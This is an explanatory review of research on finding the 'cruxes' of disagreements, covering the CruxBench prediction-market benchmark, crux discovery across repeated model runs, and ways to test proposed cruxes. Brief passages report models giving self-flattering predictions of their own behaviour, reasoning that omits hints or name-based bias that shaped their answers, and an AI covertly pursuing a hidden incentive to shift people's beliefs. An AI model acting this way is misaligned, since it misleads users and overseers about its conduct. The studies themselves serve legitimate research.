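| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.014 | 0.007 to 0.020 | 93.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.013 | 0.007 to 0.019 | 91.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.012 | 0.003 to 0.020 | 89.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.012 | 0.005 to 0.018 | 92.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.010 | 0.005 to 0.016 | 86.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.010 | 0.005 to 0.015 | 92.5% |
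| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.009 | 0.005 to 0.013 | 93.9% |
| A random moment | 0.007 | 0.006 to 0.009 | – |
| The best moment in hindsight | 0.129 | 0.100 to 0.157 | – |

For a market that starts at even odds, Claude Opus 4.6's score corresponds to a price move of about 7 percentage points, compared with about 5 for a random moment and about 21 for the best moment in hindsight. Prices moved less than this on average, by 2.7 points around Claude Opus 4.6's cruxes and 1.9 points around a random moment. The averages are lower because the score grows roughly with the square of the move, so a few large moves raise it considerably.

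The hindsight score uses the hour in each period when the price moved most, even if the cause was a complete surprise or noise, so no model could reach it. Reading 0.016 out of 0.129 as a mark of 12% would therefore be a mistake.

### The jewels and the pop group

Two of the benchmark's questions show what earns a high score. One was whether any of the stolen Louvre jewels would be returned, and five of the eight models asked about an arrest or something very close to it. Their cruxes each scored 0.135 bits, because news of two arrests raised the market's estimate from about 24% to 43%. DeepSeek-V3.1 also required charges, which came too late to move the price. Llama 3.1 8B asked whether the police would recover any jewels by mid-November, and GPT-3.5 Turbo asked whether any would turn up for sale. Neither happened, and each crux scored 0.0002 bits.

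Models often proposed similar cruxes that differed in the details. Among pairs of cruxes that were very similar in meaning and included a number, 84% used different numbers. Of all the very similar pairs, 24% ended up with different answers. A model that looks for cruxes in forecasting therefore has to choose the right threshold and date as well as the right topic.

The other question was whether NewJeans, a South Korean pop group in a contract dispute with its label, would perform again in 2025. On 12 November, news broke that the group would return, and the price jumped. Llama 3.3 70B's question had been whether the group or its members would make any public statement about their plans, and it scored 0.502 bits. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's question had been whether anyone would officially announce new group activities, such as a release or a concert. The resolver judged that nobody had, so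 that question scored 0.0007 bits.

Llama's question seems worse. The market moved because of what the statement said, and a forecaster would have learned little about that from a yes. A statement that the group was breaking up would also have counted as a yes, and it would have sent the price the other way. CruxBench still gave the question a high score because it resolved at the right moment. The formula for value of information avoids this problem because it depends on what a forecaster would learn from each answer.

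### Whether the scores mean anything

Dai and colleagues report that three models beat the random moment by a statistically significant margin, but they ran eight tests without correcting for multiple tests. The simplest correction divides the usual 5% threshold by eight, which gives about 0.6%. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4 would then fail, and Claude Opus 4.6, which passed at 1%, might fail too.

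The order of the models is also uncertain because it changes with the measure used. The drop in entropy estimates the same value of information as the Kullback–Leibler score, though usually with more noise. When Dai and colleagues used it, Claude Opus 4.6 still came first, but DeepSeek-V3.1 came second, GPT-3.5 Turbo fourth and GPT-5.4 sixth. No model did significantly better than the random moment.

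The pattern across all eight models is more convincing than any single comparison. Their scores correlated at 0.90 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from more than 50 other benchmarks. They also tracked how well the models themselves forecast the same events. Eight models is a small sample, but noise alone would rarely produce such a strong pattern. Clearer wording doesn't seem to explain it either, because GPT-3.5 Turbo scored lowest even though nearly 94% of its cruxes had a clear answer.

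Dai and colleagues also tested whether the cruxes would help a forecaster. Three other models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini) forecast each event, first with only the news articles and then also with one model's crux and the eventual answer to it. The forecasts were graded by Brier score, the average squared error of a probability forecast, which is zero for a perfect forecaster and 0.25 for someone who always says 50%. Adding Claude Opus 4.6's cruxes and their answers lowered the score from 0.198 to 0.176. The forecasters also got better at ranking events that happened above events that didn't. For a random pair with one of each, the chance that they ranked the two correctly rose from 69% to 73%.

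In this test the forecaster sees the crux's answer, so a crux needs more than a lucky date to do well. Cruxes from all eight models lowered the error at least a little, which isn't surprising because the forecaster is given information about the future. Cruxes from the higher-scoring models tended to help more. GPT-5.4 was an exception. It had the third-highest score, but its cruxes reduced the error only modestly and didn't improve the ranking. Dai and colleagues read its high-scoring cruxes and found that many were about announcements and statements of intent, which can move a market without being strong evidence of what will happen.

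The answers to the cruxes were only weakly related to the final outcomes. The answer was yes 32.4% of the time when the main event happened and 29.5% when it didn't. For each of the top three models, the difference was 11 or 12 percentage points, still too small to rule out chance. But this comparison is only fair if a yes always makes the event more likely. For NewJeans, Claude Opus 4.6 asked whether the group would appeal against a court ruling in the label's favour. A yes would have made a performance less likely, so an informative crux of this kind counts against the model.

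### How the design holds the scores down

About 64% of the cruxes resolved as no because the event hadn't happened by the deadline. If the event is an arrest, for example, the price may slip a little every day for weeks as nobody is arrested, so comparing the last day's price with the next day's misses nearly all of the change. Most cruxes may therefore have had little chance of showing a larger price change than a random moment, however well the model chose them.

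An unrelated announcement on the same day can raise a crux's score, and a leak the week before can lower it. Averaging over 293 markets cancels out much of this noise, but it can't remove a consistent bias, such as the one against events that don't happen. So although the models' scores barely beat random timing, they are a poor guide to how good the questions were.

The benchmark also left out the newest models, because Dai and colleagues needed models that had finished training before the events took place, or at least had a release date or reported training cutoff before September 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 is well behind the strongest models of December 2026. Since scores rose with general capability, newer models would probably do better, and so might a model that could search for information instead of relying on ten articles. Dai and colleagues suggest a live version in which models write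 cruxes for future events, which would remove the need for old models.

### A market is not two people

According to the instructions CruxBench gave the models, two forecasters who disagree are more likely to agree after an ideal crux resolves. But the scores estimate value of information for the market as a whole. A market has one price however much its traders disagree, so the scores don't measure whether forecasters become more likely to agree.

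If Marsh and Doyle were the only traders in a market whose price was the average of their beliefs, the price would be 55%. If the tram stop then opened on time, both would become 15 points more confident that takings will hold, and the price would rise to 70%. That change scores 0.07 bits, more than four times Claude Opus 4.6's average, but the councillors would still be 50 points apart.

Now suppose they survey customers at the till and learn that drivers bring in a third of the takings, more than Marsh thought and less than Doyle did. Marsh drops from 80% to 60%, and Doyle rises from 30% to 50%. The gap between them shrinks from 50 points to 10, but the price stays at 55%, so the best question they could have asked scores zero.

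## Finding what a model's own answers disagree about

The disputes so far have been between people, but one language model can also give conflicting answers to the same question. If the council asked a model nine times whether the closure will cut the shops' takings by more than 5%, it might answer yes six times and no three times, and its reasons for answering yes might differ. The council could treat those answers like the views of nine councillors and look for the premises that divide them.

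The answers differ because a model writes a word or part of a word at a time, and usually picks each one partly at random from the likely candidates. An early choice, such as whether to discuss parking or the tram first, affects everything after it. Researchers can find the choices that matter by stopping a model's reasoning at each step, having the model finish from there many times, and counting how often each final answer appears. In an example from *Forking Fast* (2026), the counts change smoothly through most of the text and jump at a few "forking points". This method often requires generating millions of word fragments to analyse a single piece of reasoning.

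### How one model ends up on both sides

Models usually, but not always, give the same answer when asked the same question repeatedly. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), 19 model set-ups answered each moral question about healthcare ten times, on a five- or seven-point scale. The median share of answers that matched a model's most common answer ranged from 63% to 84%, depending on the question.

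Sometimes the variation decides the outcome. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) had a small model, Qwen3-8B, decide whether to interview an applicant for an IT job. They picked eight prompts on which its decisions varied, and on average it said yes 46% of the time. Sentences describing the applicant as overqualified made a no more likely. So did sentences about some irrelevant strengths, such as speaking both English and Spanish. Whether the applicant is overqualified may therefore be a crux, although the evidence comes from only one model and one résumé.

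Disagreement between runs is also a sign that a model may be wrong. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) covers 8,000 runs of four models on multi-step tasks. Models were right 82–87% of the time when they took at most two different routes through a task across runs, but only 41–65% of the time when they took four or more.

A model's runs can reach the same answer for different reasons, so agreement among them is less reassuring than it looks. In *Quantifying Consistency in LLM Logical Reasoning via Structural Uncertainty*, Chaudhury, Wang and colleagues (2026) give an example in which five solutions to a problem all reach the same wrong answer, 20. Counting the answers would show no disagreement, but when the model repeatedly ranks the five solutions, one of them moves from first place to last.

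Highly rated answers can also contradict each other. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) describes two such answers from Claude 4.7 about whether HTTPS, the secure form of web connection, makes a site safe. According to one, HTTPS guarantees both encryption and that you have reached the right domain, while according to the other it guarantees only encryption.

### Three ways to look for the cruxes

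Reber and colleagues tested whether a model can name such points of disagreement in advance or whether someone has to generate many runs and compare them. They used forecasts of 59 games in an American college basketball tournament and of 15 events from the forecasting site Metaculus.

For the basketball games, a model with web access wrote three scouting reports on each team, one in the style of a traditional analyst, one statistical and one tactical. GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, then forecast each game nine times, once for each pairing of a report on one team with a report on the other. For Metaculus, GPT-5 nano forecast each event about 30 times and did its own web searches every time.

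The researchers then looked for cruxes in three ways:

1. **Asking in advance.** A model that had seen none of the forecasts named the factual questions on which forecasters would disagree. For the games, it read all six scouting reports. For the Metaculus events, it saw only the question.
2. **Reading one run.** A model read one randomly chosen forecast and listed the premises it depended on. This gave about twelve cruxes per game and six per event.
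3. **Comparing many runs.** A model read two forecasts at a time and listed the factual questions on which they took different sides. Nine forecasts make 36 pairs, and these produced about 160 cruxes per game, many of them paraphrases of each other.

The comparison includes pairs of forecasts that pick the same winner. Unlike the benchmark by Dai and colleagues, it needs no prediction market. Excluding the forecasts themselves, the comparisons cost an estimated 6 to 8 cents per game, asking in advance about 1 cent, and reading one run about a tenth of a cent.

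### Deciding when two cruxes are the same

To compare the lists, Reber and colleagues had to recognise the same crux in different words. They drew 25 cruxes at random from each list and had a small model, Qwen3-Reranker-8B, score every pair for similarity. It did so under three instructions, from strict to loose:

- **Same question:** the two cruxes address the same point of disagreement, however they are worded.
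- **Same resolution:** settling one would necessarily settle the other.
- **Same dispute:** settling either would end the same disagreement between two forecasters.

For example, "Will world demand for oil still be growing in ten years?" and "Will it have peaked by then?" match at every level, but "Will electric cars make up most new car sales by then?" matches them only at the loosest level. If two forecasters disagree about oil demand because they disagree about electric cars, an answer to either the oil question or the electric car question could end their dispute.

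A program then sorted the 50 cruxes into clusters. It started with each crux in its own cluster, repeatedly merged the two most similar clusters, and chose the grouping that stayed the same over the widest range of similarity scores. The overlap between the lists is the share of clusters that contain cruxes from both.

This raw percentage is hard to interpret because a crux unlike any other forms its own cluster, which can never count as shared. The researchers therefore compared it with a permutation baseline. They kept the clusters fixed, shuffled the labels showing which list each crux came from, and averaged the overlap over 1,000 shuffles.

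Here is a small example. Suppose a model predicts three cruxes for the shopping street:

- Does parking matter to the street's customers?
- Would losing parking put customers off?
- Is easy parking important for trade?

And suppose a comparison of runs discovers three others:

- Does the average driver spend over £30 a visit?
- Is drivers' average spending per visit above £30?
- Will the tram run after six?

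The program puts the three cruxes about parking in one cluster, the two about spending in another and the one about the tram in a third. No cluster contains both kinds of crux, so the overlap is 0%. The baseline is the average overlap when the labels are shuffled. There are 20 ways to choose which three of the six cruxes to call "predicted". The parking cluster gets both labels in 18 of them, the spending cluster in 12, and the tram cluster in none. The average overlap is (18 + 12 + 0) / (3 × 20), or 50%, so the real lists score 50 points below the baseline.

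A score well below the baseline means that the two lists differ systematically, because the baseline is the overlap we would expect if both were random draws from the same pool of cruxes. Here, one list is about parking and the other is about spending and trams. The score doesn't mean that random guessing would have found more cruxes, since a list of questions about football would also have an overlap of zero.

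### What the comparison found

Cruxes named in advance scored far below the baseline in both sets of forecasts, however strict the matching:

| Matching | Games: overlap | Games: shuffled labels | Metaculus: overlap | Metaculus: shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same question | 5.6% | 33.4% | 21.9% | 58.0% |
| Same resolution | 13.4% | 39.2% | 39.9% | 70.9% |
| Same dispute | 12.8% | 41.2% | 39.7% | 68.9% |

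The middle row shows the study's main result. At that level, 55 of the 59 games and 13 of the 15 events fell below their own baselines, and in nine games the two lists had no cluster in common. The Metaculus percentages are higher partly because the program made only about five clusters per event, compared with about 20 per game, and larger clusters are more likely to include cruxes from both lists.

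In the 29 games where the nine forecasts didn't all pick the same team, the overlap was 16.0% against a baseline of 40.5%, so lack of disagreement about the winner doesn't explain the result. The discovered cruxes were also consistent enough for a list to match. When the researchers split them into random halves, the halves overlapped 3.4 times as much as the predicted and discovered lists did.

Three larger models with public weights also scored below the baseline on the games. Qwen3-32B was 13.9 points below it, with up to 25 cruxes on each side. Gemma 4 31B was 15.9 points below and gpt-oss-120b was 7.1 below, both with up to 12 cruxes on each side. These gaps aren't comparable because the models wrote different numbers of cruxes and at different levels of detail.

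### Why the two lists differ

Part of the difference is that the discovered cruxes are more specific. For a game between Iowa State and Kentucky, one predicted crux was "Does free-throw performance become a decisive factor?" One discovered crux concerned the claim that "Iowa State forced 23 turnovers against Arizona State on March 7." Across all the games, 91% of the discovered cruxes stated a specific value like this, compared with 32% of the predicted ones.

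Reber and colleagues therefore asked the model for cruxes as specific as the discovered ones, and 97% of its new cruxes stated a value. The gap narrowed from 24.7 points to 16.4, but only because the baseline fell from about 42% to 33%. The overlap stayed at about 17%, so the model had matched the style without finding more of the right cruxes. In the Metaculus forecasts, the effect of the new prompt was too small to distinguish from the variation between two draws of the same prompt.

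The researchers also had a model write down the evidence behind each crux, then matched the cruxes by that evidence instead of by their wording. The gap remained at 20 to 24 points. In the games, 75% of the discovered cruxes rested on evidence such as a season statistic, a ranking or a win–loss record, but only 11% of the predicted ones did. The researchers conclude that the two lists cover different things.

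That seems right, but some of the discovered cruxes may come from the experiment's design. Each forecast used only one report per team, so two forecasts could differ because of a fact or an error that appeared in only one report. For example, two of the reports on Iowa State gave its record as 27 wins and 7 losses, and the third gave 26 and 6. A model reading all the reports together would have little reason to expect a dispute about the record, and settling it would hardly change anyone's pick.

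The prompts may also have made the task harder. The five prompts for the games asked the model where analysts might disagree, not where its own forecasts might. One of them said that the analysts all had the same evidence, but the nine forecasts were not all based on the same evidence. One of the eleven Metaculus prompts asked the model to imagine many copies of itself, but GPT-5.4 was predicting the forecasts of a different model, GPT-5 nano. The study is therefore good evidence that a generic request for cruxes misses many of the points on which runs will disagree, but weaker evidence about what a model could say if asked directly about its own future answers.

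In the Metaculus test, the predictor also lacked the search results that the forecasts used. For the question about Frontier Airlines, several forecasts cited the restructuring of a rival, Spirit Airlines, and a score that estimates bankruptcy risk from a company's accounts. Both came from web searches. GPT-5.4 is much more expensive than GPT-5 nano, but it could have named them only if it had learned about them in training.

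### How much one run reveals

Cruxes from a single forecast resembled the discovered cruxes more closely. In the games, their overlap was 18.8%, against a baseline of 25.1%. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers had removed any discovered crux that came from comparing that forecast with another. In the Metaculus events, the single-forecast cruxes matched about as well as shuffled labels would, with an overlap of 48.5% against 44.0%.

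But a list can resemble a larger collection and still leave most of it out. For the games, the cruxes from one forecast covered only 28.6% of the discovered cruxes, against a baseline of 37.8%. The predicted cruxes covered 25.7%, against a baseline of 68.4%. The baselines differ so much mainly because one forecast yields about twelve cruxes, while the predicted list had 25. The list from one forecast therefore covered about as much as the predicted list with about half as many cruxes.

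The number of distinct cruxes found for a game kept rising with more forecasts, from about four with two forecasts to 28 with nine. A tenth would probably have added a few more. For the Metaculus events, the number levelled off at about five, although the program grouped those cruxes much more coarsely.

Comparing the forecasts in pairs may not be essential. When Reber and colleagues extracted cruxes from each of the nine forecasts separately and pooled them, the overlap with the discovered cruxes was 28.2%, against a baseline of 30.8%. So most of the benefit seems to come from reading many forecasts. But pairing them records which forecasts took which side, which helps anyone who wants to settle the disagreement. In *AIA Forecaster* (2025), for example, a supervising model looks for disagreements among ten forecasts and searches for evidence to resolve them.

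### What the score leaves out

All these percentages depend on a small model's judgment of which cruxes match. Reber and colleagues chose the model's instructions by how well its results agreed with those of another model, GPT-5.4 nano, and did not compare them with people's judgments. In the 2,000 pairs they used to choose the instructions, GPT-5.4 nano found only 34 matches, and the chosen method caught about two-thirds of them at the same-resolution level. Only three of the 34 were between a predicted crux and a discovered one, which is far too few to show how accurate the method is on the pairs that determine the overlap.

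Because every crux counts equally, a list of nine trivial cruxes could outscore a list that names only the premise that decides the outcome. Reber and colleagues suggest weighting each crux by its value of information, but they haven't tried it. They also didn't test whether seeing the cruxes helps people make better decisions, which is the main reason to find them.

Comparing runs can't reveal a mistake that all of them share. One of the Frontier forecasts, made on 1 March 2026, treated it as known that the airline had not filed for bankruptcy by 1 May, two months later. It counted this as evidence twice in a calculation that lowered the chance of bankruptcy from 46% to 8%. Without those two entries, the calculation gives 83%. That figure isn't credible either, because the forecast also counts Spirit's troubles several times, but it shows how much the result depended on something nobody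 could have known at the time. If the other forecasts made the same mistake, no pair would disagree about it, so it wouldn't appear on the list of cruxes.

### How well models know their own reasoning

Reber and colleagues' other tests give little reason to expect a model to do better when asked about itself. When they mixed two models across the roles, each predicted the cruxes of its own forecasts only about one percentage point better than those of the other model's forecasts.

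Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, reached a similar conclusion about behaviour. They measured how often models did things like giving up a correct answer when a user pushed back, and asked the models to predict these rates for different situations. The predictions had a correlation of only 0.04 with the models' behaviour, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. This rose to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test questions. The correlation was higher when models were asked how "capable AI agents in general" would behave (0.28), and when the prediction was the average of what other models predicted about themselves (0.35).

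The models seemed to know how AI assistants tend to behave, but little about how they themselves differed from other assistants. Asking about "you" mainly made the answers more flattering. The models predicted rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro did not describe themselves detectably more accurately than smaller models on the tests that allowed a comparison.

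Other studies have found that models have some self-knowledge. *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) reports that models predicted features of their own output better than other models could. In one task, the researchers let a model reason about two-option ethical dilemmas, ten times each, and recorded how often it chose each option. They then asked it to predict its choice without reasoning first. GPT-5.2's predictions were closer to the choices it made after reasoning than were the answers it gave when asked to resolve the dilemmas without reasoning.

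These results may be compatible. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model can learn to report a property of its next answer because the computation that produces the answer already contains that property, whereas no single computation contains the model's average behaviour across many situations. The cruxes of a forecast fall between these two cases, since they concern many runs of one prompt. GPT-5.2 also predicted its verdicts, not its reasons. A model could predict that it will back Iowa State in six runs out of nine without predicting that the runs will split over turnovers.

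Researchers also disagree about what successful self-prediction shows. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), some attribute it to similarity, since models predict similar models well and every model is most similar to itself. The paper attributes self-prediction to a model's access to its own learned concepts, but finds no proof in these studies that models are aware of how they process information.

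Larger models may do better at a task closer to naming a crux. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models had to edit a text so that their own answer about it would change. The share of edits that worked rose 12 points with each doubling of model size. The strongest models of December 2026 therefore might not fail Reber and colleagues' test as badly as GPT-5.4 nano did. But in this task the model has a specific text and answer to work with, whereas a crux named in advance concerns reasoning that doesn't exist yet.

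Explanations given after an answer can also be useful. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that people and models predict a model's answer to a slightly altered question better if they have seen its explanation of the original answer. This fits the finding that one finished forecast revealed more than asking in advance.

But a model's written reasoning may not be what produced its answer. This affects the discovered cruxes too, because they come from that reasoning. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested 16 models on sentiment and mathematics problems. In general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4, fewer than 18% of the written steps were necessary for the answer. In o4-mini, a model trained specifically to reason, 74–88% were necessary on most tasks. Two forecasts could therefore disagree about turnovers in their written reasoning even if neither pick depended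 on turnovers.

The reasoning can also omit something that affected the answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes tests in which researchers planted hints about the answer in a prompt. The models used the hints but acknowledged them in only a minority of cases. In Macar and colleagues' hiring test, the reasoning almost never mentioned the candidate's race or gender, which the model could guess from the name. Yet changing the name on the same résumé changed how often the model wrote particular sentences, and on average those sentences accounted for 77.5% of the difference between its decisions about Black women and white men. The researchers found the name's effect by changing the name and comparing hundreds of runs. Reading one run, or comparing runs for one name, would not have revealed it.

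## Testing whether a proposed crux is the real one

A model's written reasoning can leave out what produced its answer, and so can a person's account of their own opinions. This makes a proposed crux hard to check. Suppose a model is given the minutes and its answer is that Marsh and Doyle's dispute depends on whether drivers bring in at least a third of the takings. That may be the crux, or it may be a point that only sounds important.

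The councillors can help settle whether a proposed crux is the real one by judging the model's account of their views, saying how each answer to the crux would change their forecasts, and looking at real evidence. The model's developers can test it on disputes in which they planted the crux, and check that its answer doesn't change for irrelevant reasons. Each test catches only some mistakes.

### Asking the parties

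The quickest test is to show each councillor the model's account and ask whether it states his view fairly, and whether he would change his forecast if he learned he was wrong about the drivers' share. This catches crude mistakes, such as attributing a premise to the wrong man. But yes answers are weaker evidence than they seem, because people are often wrong about their own reasons.

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe asking 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was best. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned the position of the stockings, and when the interviewers asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

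People also make the opposite mistake of citing something that didn't affect them, and this is more likely to produce a false crux. In another of the experiments, 152 students read a passage from a novel in which a drunk mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib. Of the students who read the description, 86% said it had increased the passage's emotional impact, yet students who never saw it reported just as much impact.

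People who only read about such situations predicted much the same reasons that the participants gave. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people often explain themselves with a general theory of what would affect anyone. If so, Doyle and a model reading the minutes might name the same plausible reason, and their agreement would be only weak evidence that it was the real one.

Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected mistakes, so their experiments don't show that people are always wrong. They also admit that some people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. A critique, *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981), argues that their review of earlier research was selective and that participants may have been responding to what they thought was expected of them.

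More recent work found much better self-knowledge. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), people made 100 choices between pairs of homes to rent, each described by nine features, and then said how much each feature had counted. The average correlation between these reports and the weights that best explained the choices was 0.80 in one study and 0.86 in another, and 0.57 in a similar study about films. Observers who saw all of a person's choices were less accurate than that person about how much each feature had counted.

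So asking Doyle is worthwhile, but his task is harder than that of the people choosing homes. They had the features listed in front of them and had just made 100 similar decisions. About half of these people had relied on a single feature. Doyle made one forecast, and nobody has listed everything that might have influenced it.

### Agreeing with the wrong account

People may also accept an opinion that isn't theirs. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked 160 people in a park to rate how far they agreed with twelve moral statements. A hidden strip of paper then turned two statements into their opposites while leaving the ratings unchanged. When the researchers asked people to read these answers aloud and explain them, 69% accepted at least one of the two reversals, and many argued fluently for the opposite of the view they had given minutes before.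 People were more likely to notice when they felt strongly, but they still missed 31% of the reversals when their rating was at either end of the scale.

This mistake, known as choice blindness, may not change people's views much. In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) tried a similar trick in Argentina, and it didn't change how people intended to vote. People were also less confident about the altered answers, even when they hadn't noticed the change, so it helps to ask Doyle how sure he is. But in *Depolarizing American voters*, false feedback made people see themselves as more open to competing candidates, at least briefly. Showing Doyle a wrong account of his view could therefore change the view slightly.

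Text written by AI is especially easy to accept. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people choose the better of two AI responses and then justify their choice, but sometimes showed them the rejected response as if they had chosen it. Participants missed 91% of the swaps. The responses were unfamiliar to them, and they had little reason to care about them.

People show the same readiness when the text is about their own politics. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs about their political opinions. An AI model then wrote its own version of each paragraph, which the participants had to edit until it reflected their opinion. They changed it only 23% of the time, and in 63% of cases they preferred it to their own paragraph. In about half of those cases, they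 said it reflected their opinion better.

Readers who didn't know which paragraphs involved AI rated the opinions in those paragraphs 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale, and the writers 7.8 points more confident. Most writers had said they didn't want AI to make them seem more extreme. Yet in a follow-up study, warning writers about this had no reliable effect on how often they edited the text or preferred it. So if a model changed Doyle's "drivers spend a lot" to "the street can't survive without drivers", he might well approve.

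*Reactive Writers* (2026) found that people writing with AI often accepted suggestions just because they didn't contradict what the writers meant to say. One participant agreed with points they "hadn't actually thought of at the time". Such a point could still be a crux for Doyle, but his agreement doesn't show that it is.

It would help if each councillor wrote down his own crux before seeing the model's. The model could then write a second, equally fluent account based on a decoy, such as delivery hours. If 80% of people approve the proposed crux and 75% approve the decoy, their approval is almost no evidence that the proposed crux is the real one.

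### Asking what each answer would change

A better test is for the interviewer to ask Doyle about several candidate cruxes without revealing which one the model chose. The interviewer reads them out in random order, preferably without knowing the model's choice either. For each one, he gives the chance that the answer is yes, his forecast if it is, and his forecast if it isn't.

Doyle currently sees a 70% chance that takings will fall by more than 5%. He might answer like this:

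| Question | Chance of yes | Forecast if yes | Forecast if no | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do drivers bring in at least a third of the takings? | 80% | 82% | 22% | 60 points |
| Can deliveries move to early morning? | 50% | 65% | 75% | 10 points |
| Will the tram run until midnight? | 40% | 67% | 72% | 5 points |

If the model had proposed delivery hours, these answers would expose the mistake. Marsh then answers the same questions, because a double crux would have to change his mind too.

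The secrecy matters because people tend to go along with a suggestion. If Doyle knew a computer had identified the drivers' share as the heart of the dispute, he might give larger numbers for it. Asking him again a week later would show how noisy his answers are. If the difference for a single question changed by 20 points between sittings, there would be no reason to prefer a question that scored 10 to one that scored 5.

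This test can't find a crux that isn't on the list, so the interviewer should leave room for Doyle to add one. It can also miss cases where two questions matter only together. The main weakness is that the answers are hypothetical. Doyle may say that he would drop to 22%, then see the survey and object that it covered a fortnight of unusually fine weather. (CruxBench's market scores use real reactions to real news, but they are the reactions of traders, not of the two councillors.)

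### Giving people evidence

To find out what changes people's minds, researchers have to give them evidence. Suppose they recruit residents who expect takings to fall and believe both that drivers spend a lot and that deliveries can't move to early morning. A random half see a survey showing that drivers bring in little of the money, and the other half see an equally convincing plan for early deliveries. If the drivers' share is the crux for most of these residents, the first group's forecasts should change more.

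Such a trial needs a lot of people. Suppose the researchers want to detect a difference of 10 points between the groups' average changes, and that individual changes have a standard deviation of 25 points. They accept a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none, and want an 80% chance of finding one that really is 10 points. The number of people needed in each group is about

> 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 25² / 10² = 98

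The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. Because the difference is squared, detecting a 5-point difference would take four times as many people, or 392 in each group.

The best evidence that tailored arguments can produce changes of this size comes from *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). In the study, 2,190 Americans each described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence in a three-round conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later.

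A follow-up study, *Just the Facts* (2026), varied the AI's instructions to find out why such conversations work. The effect was much weaker when the AI was told to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterarguments. When it could give facts and counterarguments but wasn't told to persuade, belief fell by 11.6 points. The data were about nine times more likely if this version worked as well as the standard one than if it didn't. Researchers testing a crux could therefore present evidence neutrally, but they would need equally strong facts for both groups. Otherwise, the group given better facts might change its views more, regardless of what the crux was.

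In these studies, a model summarises each person's conspiracy belief, and the person rates the summary. If the summary includes their evidence, a lower rating might mean only that they have given up a piece of evidence and still believe the theory. A test of cruxes would have the same problem. In another version, the researchers therefore removed the personal evidence from the summary. Ratings still fell by 13.3 points, so people did doubt the theory itself more.

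None of this shows which premise mattered, because the AI could discuss several in one conversation. Beliefs can also change for reasons unrelated to a crux. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), people's beliefs moved by an average of 15.8 points in one direction or the other after talking to an AI. In four of the six conditions, the AI pursued a hidden incentive. If Doyle's forecast moved that far after a conversation about drivers, he might have been responding to pressure or flattery. Comparing two groups helps if both conversations have the same style and length.

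A real crux can also fail the test. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) found that people who were led to see a model as politically biased were less likely to find it persuasive, by 0.31 standard deviations under the stronger treatment. If residents think the model is on the council's side, they may ignore good evidence about the premise their forecast depends on.

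To allow for this, the researchers should measure belief in the premise as well as in the conclusion. Suppose the survey lowers people's confidence that drivers bring in a large share by 40 points and their forecast of falling takings by 20. The delivery plan lowers their confidence that deliveries can't move by 50 points, but the forecast by only 5. The forecast then falls by half a point for each point of confidence lost about drivers, and by a tenth of a point for each point lost about deliveries.

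If a poor survey changed belief about drivers by only 8 points, the forecast would fall by about 4. A trial that measured only forecasts would make deliveries seem more important. But dividing the change in the forecast by the change in belief is valid only if the evidence affects the forecast through the premise alone. A careful survey might also convince residents that the council is competent, which could itself change their forecasts.

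This trial shows what matters to residents in general. Marsh and Doyle are only two people, and once they have seen the survey, researchers can't test how they would respond to the delivery plan without it. To test a crux-finding model, researchers could instead recruit about 200 people from many disputes and give each person evidence on either the crux the model proposed for them or another contested point. The results would show whether the model's choices are better on average, but not whether it was right about Doyle.

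### Planting the crux in advance

When real people disagree, nobody knows for certain what the crux is. Researchers can avoid this problem by constructing a dispute. They have language models play two parties who share seven beliefs about a street closure and differ on an eighth. After the two parties argue, the researchers ask another model to find the difference from the transcript.

The planted difference has to be a real crux. To check, the researchers can give the second party the first party's belief and run the argument again. If the two still disagree, something else is dividing them. Planting a decoy also helps, such as a disagreement about the tram timetable that doesn't affect either forecast. Without one, a model can succeed by finding any difference. The scripted debates that Reber and colleagues used to generate cruxes don't provide such a test, because the model that wrote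 each debate also determined its cruxes.

The IoA-Suite benchmark comes close to this design. Liu, Luo and colleagues built it to study disagreements that people don't notice (*Illusion of Alignment*, 2026). In one example, a manager tells an engineer to learn Torch, and the engineer agrees. The manager means an old programming tool, but the engineer spends a week learning its modern successor, PyTorch.

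GPT-5.4 generated the benchmark by inventing pairs of colleagues with private goals and assumptions and planting several disagreements between them. It then wrote a conversation for each pair in which they could not openly debate these disagreements. The tested model saw the conversation and the colleagues' public roles, and wrote multiple-choice questions meant to reveal where they differed. Another model answered each question twice, once as each colleague, using that colleague's private information. A question succeeded if the two answers differed and a judge could match the difference to a planted disagreement.

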